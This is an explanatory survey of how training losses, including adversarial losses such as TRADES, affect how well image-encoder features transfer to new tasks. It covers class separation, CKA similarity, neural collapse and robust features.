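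Switching to another robust encoder may not stop an attacker who has already fooled one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that images made to fool a question-answering system with one robust encoder can also fool systems that use other robust encoders, including TeCoA and FARE.

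## Why would a loss function change how well features transfer?

The best-supported explanation is that some losses pack the images of each class more tightly together in the network's last layers, which removes differences that a new task may need. The evidence is strong for ordinary training but indirect for adversarial losses. Adversarial training may also make the features from different losses more alike, which would reduce the effect of the choice of loss on transfer.

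### Higher accuracy but worse transfer

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues compared nine losses without adversarial attacks. They trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each loss, then reused the encoders on eight other datasets, using both linear probing and full fine-tuning.

"Softmax" in the table below is ordinary cross-entropy, and most of the other losses are small changes to it. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Dropout switches off random features during training. Sigmoid treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Cosine softmax computes each class score from the angle between the features $z$ and the head's weights $w_j$ for that class:

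$$s_j = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(w_j, z)}{\tau} + b_j,$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature and $b_j$ a constant for each class. The third column gives class separation, a measure of how tightly each class clusters.

| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food, frozen | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Average of eight, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
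| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 72.6% | 54.7% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| Normalised scores | 77.8% | 0.517 | 66.3% | 45.4% | 92.0% | 85.2% |
| Penalty on head weights | 77.7% | 0.572 | 70.6% | 50.3% | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| Penalty on large scores | 77.7% | 0.601 | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
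| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Softmax had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the best frozen features on most of the other datasets. Cosine softmax was 0.9 points better on ImageNet but almost 24 points worse on Cars with frozen features. After full fine-tuning, both losses reached 91.3% on Cars. Cosine softmax still had a slightly lower average, mostly because it scored 56.9% on SUN397, compared with 63.4% for softmax.

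Salman and colleagues found that robust networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better to CIFAR-10. This need not contradict the results above, because their study varied the architecture and kept the loss fixed. A better architecture can improve the features for many tasks, while a better loss may only fit them more closely to the classes in the training data.

### Where in the network the losses differ

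To find out which layers a loss changes, Kornblith and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two sets of features are. The calculation has two steps:

1. Run the same $n$ images through both networks. For each network, make an $n \times n$ table $K$ whose entries measure how alike the features of each pair of images are, after subtracting the average features.
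2. Treat the two tables as long vectors and compute their cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_1, K_2 \rangle}{\|K_1\|\,\|K_2\|}.$$

CKA is high when pairs of images that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. Rotating or rescaling all the features doesn't change it, so it can compare networks that store similar information in different units.

By this measure, networks trained with different losses were very similar through about the first two-thirds of their layers and differed clearly only in the last few blocks. Softmax networks also had more active final features, with 92.8% nonzero for a typical image, compared with less than 25% for cosine softmax, normalised scores and squared error.

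Full fine-tuning removes most of the differences between losses because it substantially changes the last layers, where the losses differ. Linear probing leaves those layers unchanged.

### How tight classes lose information

Kornblith and colleagues define class separation as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs of images. If two images of the same class are 0.3 apart on average and any two images 0.6 apart, class separation is 0.5. In the softmax networks, the average distance within a class was about 65% of the overall average. For cosine softmax it was 36%, and for squared error 16%.

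Clustering each class's features tightly helps tell those classes apart, but a new task may depend on differences within them. ImageNet has only a few kinds of car, while the Cars dataset labels each car by its exact model. If an encoder gave every convertible identical features, no new head could tell one convertible from another. Real networks don't go that far, but the smaller the remaining differences, the harder it is for a head to use them.

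Across the nine losses, those with greater class separation tended to have worse linear-probing accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.93). The losses also differ in other ways, so Kornblith and colleagues ran a test that changed only the temperature of cosine softmax. If an image's similarity to the correct class is 0.1 higher than to a single rival class, a temperature of 0.01 makes the score gap 10, and the correct class gets 99.995% of the probability. At 0.08, the gap is 1.25 and the correct class gets only 78%, so training keeps pulling the image towards its class.

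| Temperature | ImageNet | Class separation | CIFAR-100, frozen | Cars, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 76.5% | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 76.2% | 58.5% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 73.8% | 45.1% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 69.8% | 33.3% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 66.5% | 25.7% |

As the temperature of cosine softmax rises from 0.04, ImageNet accuracy hardly changes, but class separation keeps increasing and accuracy on Cars falls by 19 points. Changes in ImageNet accuracy therefore don't explain the drop on Cars. At a temperature of 0.02, cosine softmax has about the same class separation as ordinary softmax and transfers almost as well, which would be hard to explain if some other property of the loss caused the poor transfer.

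As expected, tight classes help when the new task has the same classes as the old one. When Kornblith and colleagues trained new heads for the original ImageNet classes on 40,000 images, softmax features did worst and features with greater separation did better. Several losses with moderately higher separation also beat softmax on Pets, unlike on the other transfer datasets, and 25 of the 37 breeds in Pets are also ImageNet classes.

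Stronger data augmentation, such as more varied crops and colours, improved ImageNet accuracy without changing class separation much, so higher accuracy does not always require tighter classes.

### Why contrastive features keep more variety

A contrastive loss without labels does not pull images of the same class together, so it keeps the features of two photographs of convertibles apart. If a new task depends on variety within classes, features trained with this loss should transfer better than those trained with cross-entropy, at least when the encoder is frozen.

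In *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in ordinary training. They pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with cross-entropy, a label-free contrastive loss, a supervised contrastive loss, and combinations of these, then tested transfer to 12 new datasets, including satellite images, skin lesions, chest X-rays and handwritten characters. With linear probing, the cross-entropy encoder averaged 75.67%, and all the contrastive encoders did better. The best encoder combined the two contrastive losses and had a lead of 5.63 points over cross-entropy. After full fine-tuning, its lead was only 0.43 points, or 1.48 with only 1,000 training images.

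Contrastive methods use stronger image alterations than ordinary classifiers, but that explains little of the gain. A cross-entropy network trained with similar alterations averaged 75.91%. After 80 passes through ImageNet, the cross-entropy encoder's transfer accuracy barely improved, while the contrastive encoders' kept rising.

Islam and colleagues suggest two reasons why contrastive networks transfer better. First, the last layers of these networks keep more of the simple visual information found in the early layers. The similarity (CKA) between the first and last stages was 0.12 for the supervised contrastive network and 0.10 for cross-entropy, a very small difference. Second, features vary more within each class. They illustrate this with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional features on a flat map, where the contrastive classes look more spread out. Such maps can distort distances, so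 this is weaker evidence than a direct measurement of class separation.

A better test is to add the label-free contrastive loss to cross-entropy and vary its weight. ImageNet accuracy was highest at a weight of 1 and transfer accuracy at 2, as the trade-off found by Kornblith and colleagues would predict. Above 2, transfer accuracy fell too. An encoder needs to keep some differences between images of the same class, but spreading images too far apart doesn't help.

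The supervised contrastive loss transferred better than cross-entropy, which is harder to fit into this explanation. The loss pulls all images of a class together, so it should produce tight classes and transfer badly. It may transfer well because much of the tightening happens in the projection head, which researchers discard after training, so the encoder's features stay more varied.

The same uncertainty applies to adversarial methods such as ASCL, which is designed to reduce distances within a class relative to distances between classes. This could lower its accuracy on new tasks, but the supervised contrastive result shows that it doesn't have to. The variety explanation fits AdvCL's better clean transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, but not its slight disadvantage when transferring from CIFAR-100.

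### Neural collapse under adversarial training

Tight classes have an extreme form called neural collapse, which can appear when training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly. It has four parts:

1. All training images of a class end up with nearly the same features.
2. After subtracting the overall average, the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C-1)$. The angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
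3. The head's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The network's prediction is therefore simply the class whose mean is nearest.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, looked for this pattern in two convolutional networks, mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network for 400 epochs, either normally, with adversarial cross-entropy, or with TRADES at β = 6. The training attacks used ten-step PGD at 8/255.

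Ordinary training collapsed the features of clean images onto their class means, but this gave no protection. An attack still moved an image's features from the mean of its own class to near the mean of another. With adversarial cross-entropy, the features of clean and attacked training images collapsed onto the same class means, though those of the attacked images remained somewhat more scattered.

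Training with TRADES did not produce neural collapse. Both parts of its loss fell close to zero, so the network had fitted the training data, but the measures of variation were about ten times as high as under adversarial cross-entropy. The class means didn't approach the regular arrangement either. Neural collapse is therefore not necessary for robustness.

The extra scatter of attacked images could also matter for robustness transfer. Suppose two car models belong to one training class, and their features are 0.2 apart. Any linear head that separates them must put its boundary between them, so at least one lies within 0.1 of the boundary. An attack that moves its features by 0.1 toward the boundary can then change the prediction. The same attack may be harmless on the original task, where the class means are much farther apart, so an encoder that is robust for its training classes can still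 be fragile for finer ones.

### Does TRADES transfer better as a result?

If collapse makes features less reusable, an encoder pretrained with TRADES should transfer better than one pretrained with adversarial cross-entropy. The advantage should be largest with linear probing and shrink with full fine-tuning. This is a prediction, because Su and colleagues did not measure transfer.

The closest experiments don't test this prediction, because neither compares encoders pretrained with TRADES to encoders pretrained with adversarial cross-entropy. *ProFeAT* (2024) transferred TRADES-pretrained encoders from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to STL-10, but compared them with self-supervised encoders, one of which did better. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared the two losses, but only for fine-tuning.

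The advantage may also be smaller than the collapse results suggest. Su and colleagues found that the features of training images collapsed after 400 passes. The features of test images did not collapse, and robust training left them even further from collapse than ordinary training did. Most people also stop adversarial training early to avoid robust overfitting, probably well before collapse sets in. An adversarial cross-entropy encoder saved at that point may have lost much less variety than the ones in this experiment.

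*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes how this loss of variety might happen. Early in adversarial training, a network learns both features specific to one class and features that several classes share, such as wheels, which appear on both cars and trucks. A wheel feature helps to rule out cats and dogs, but it also raises the truck score for a picture of a car. Once the loss is low, the higher truck score hurts more than the feature helps, so the network relies on the feature less. The paper attributes part of robust overfitting to this change.

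Shared features are likely to also be useful for new tasks, since a new class can be a new combination of old parts. If so, stopping training early should improve transfer as well as robustness on the original dataset. The paper doesn't test this, but it would be easy to test by saving the same network at several points during training.

### Do robust features become alike whatever the loss?

Other evidence suggests that the loss matters less once training includes an attack. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a label-free contrastive loss, a supervised contrastive loss and cross-entropy. They used CKA to compare the layers of networks trained with different losses. Only the lower layers were similar after ordinary training, but adversarial training noticeably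 increased the similarity, including in the higher layers. They conclude that adversarial training moves networks towards a universal set of features.

The feature purification theory also suggests that different robust losses may produce similar features, because it predicts a similar effect for classification and contrastive pretraining. If all robust losses led to nearly the same features, the choice of loss would make little difference to transfer.

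The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Ghofrani and colleagues' heatmaps show that similarity increased, but make the size of the increase hard to judge. They also trained each encoder and its head on the same dataset, so they did not measure transfer. Despite the increased similarity, the label-free contrastive networks were less robust than the others when the encoder was frozen, and their features for clean and attacked inputs diverged in the middle layers. Adversarial full fine-tuning with labels reduced this divergence and made the contrastive network the most robust of the three.

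CKA can also miss exactly the kind of difference that matters for transfer. Suppose one network's features vary in two independent directions. The first separates the training classes and has a variance of 10, and the second separates varieties within a class and has a variance of 1. Another network has only the first direction. The CKA between them is

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2}\,\times 10} \approx 0.995.$$

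The two networks look almost identical, but only the first lets a new head tell the varieties apart.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found a similar mismatch in trained networks. They used CKA and three other similarity measures to compare robust networks with different architectures. On ImageNet, features became more alike as the training budget increased, but the networks' predictions agreed less. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, most measures showed no clear increase in similarity on normal images.

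One result from Klabunde and colleagues favours the idea that the loss matters less for transfer. When they replaced the heads of the robust ImageNet networks with new linear ones, the networks' predictions agreed more, so much of the disagreement had come from the heads, which transfer discards. But the new heads classified the same ImageNet classes, and the networks differed in architecture rather than loss.

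Two studies compared adversarial losses more directly, by looking at what the networks ignore or respond to. Both used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

- *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) asks how far two networks ignore the same changes to an image. Networks trained with adversarial cross-entropy and TRADES had fairly high shared invariance, but pairs that included MART did not. Two networks that both used adversarial cross-entropy had much more in common than networks with different losses.
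- Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, searched for small, smooth distortions of an image that affect one group of networks more than another. The difference between ordinary networks and robust ones was 0.99 for adversarial cross-entropy, 1.22 for TRADES and 1.14 for MART. Between adversarial cross-entropy and TRADES it was only 0.28.

The studies' results differ on MART, which Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani could hardly distinguish from adversarial cross-entropy. Both results may be right, because the two studies changed the images in different ways. Together they suggest that the choice of robust loss alters the features, but much less than adversarial training itself does. Neither study measured transfer, and even a small difference in sensitivity could matter for a task that depends on it.

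### Robust features are useful to more than one kind of training

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* found that robust features stay useful when the learning method changes, but non-robust ones mostly don't. This may be why features become more alike after adversarial training.

The researchers make an image with only robust features by adjusting an unrelated starting image until an adversarially trained network gives it nearly the same features as the original image. The result contains little besides the features a robust network uses. Doing the same with an ordinary network gives images with non-robust features, which look like noise to people.

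They then trained encoders on each set of images in four ways: with cross-entropy, with SimCLR's contrastive loss, by filling in hidden parts of an image, and by removing noise from an image. Each encoder's score is its linear-probing accuracy divided by that of an encoder trained the same way on normal images. If normal images give 90% and robust-feature images 72%, the score is 0.8.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. With the contrastive loss, non-robust features scored 0.433. Similarly, adversarial examples made on one supervised network usually fooled supervised networks with other architectures, but seldom fooled a network with the same architecture trained in a different way.

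Much of the difference between networks trained with different losses may therefore lie in their non-robust features. If adversarial training removes these, the networks have to rely on the remaining features, which are more similar across losses. That would explain the rise in similarity that Ghofrani and colleagues found.

Some fragility may not involve features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) examined adversarial examples that fool one network but hardly any others. Random alterations of the kind used in training, such as crops, restored the correct answer for about 86% of them, while ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. The examples that rarely fool other networks seem to exploit quirks of a single network, and training that removes such quirks should not hurt performance on a new task.

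Training an encoder on robust features, even ones that are useful under many losses, does not by itself make it robust to tiny changes in the image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports results for four encoders trained on robust-feature images without any attack, and the least robust kept only 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.
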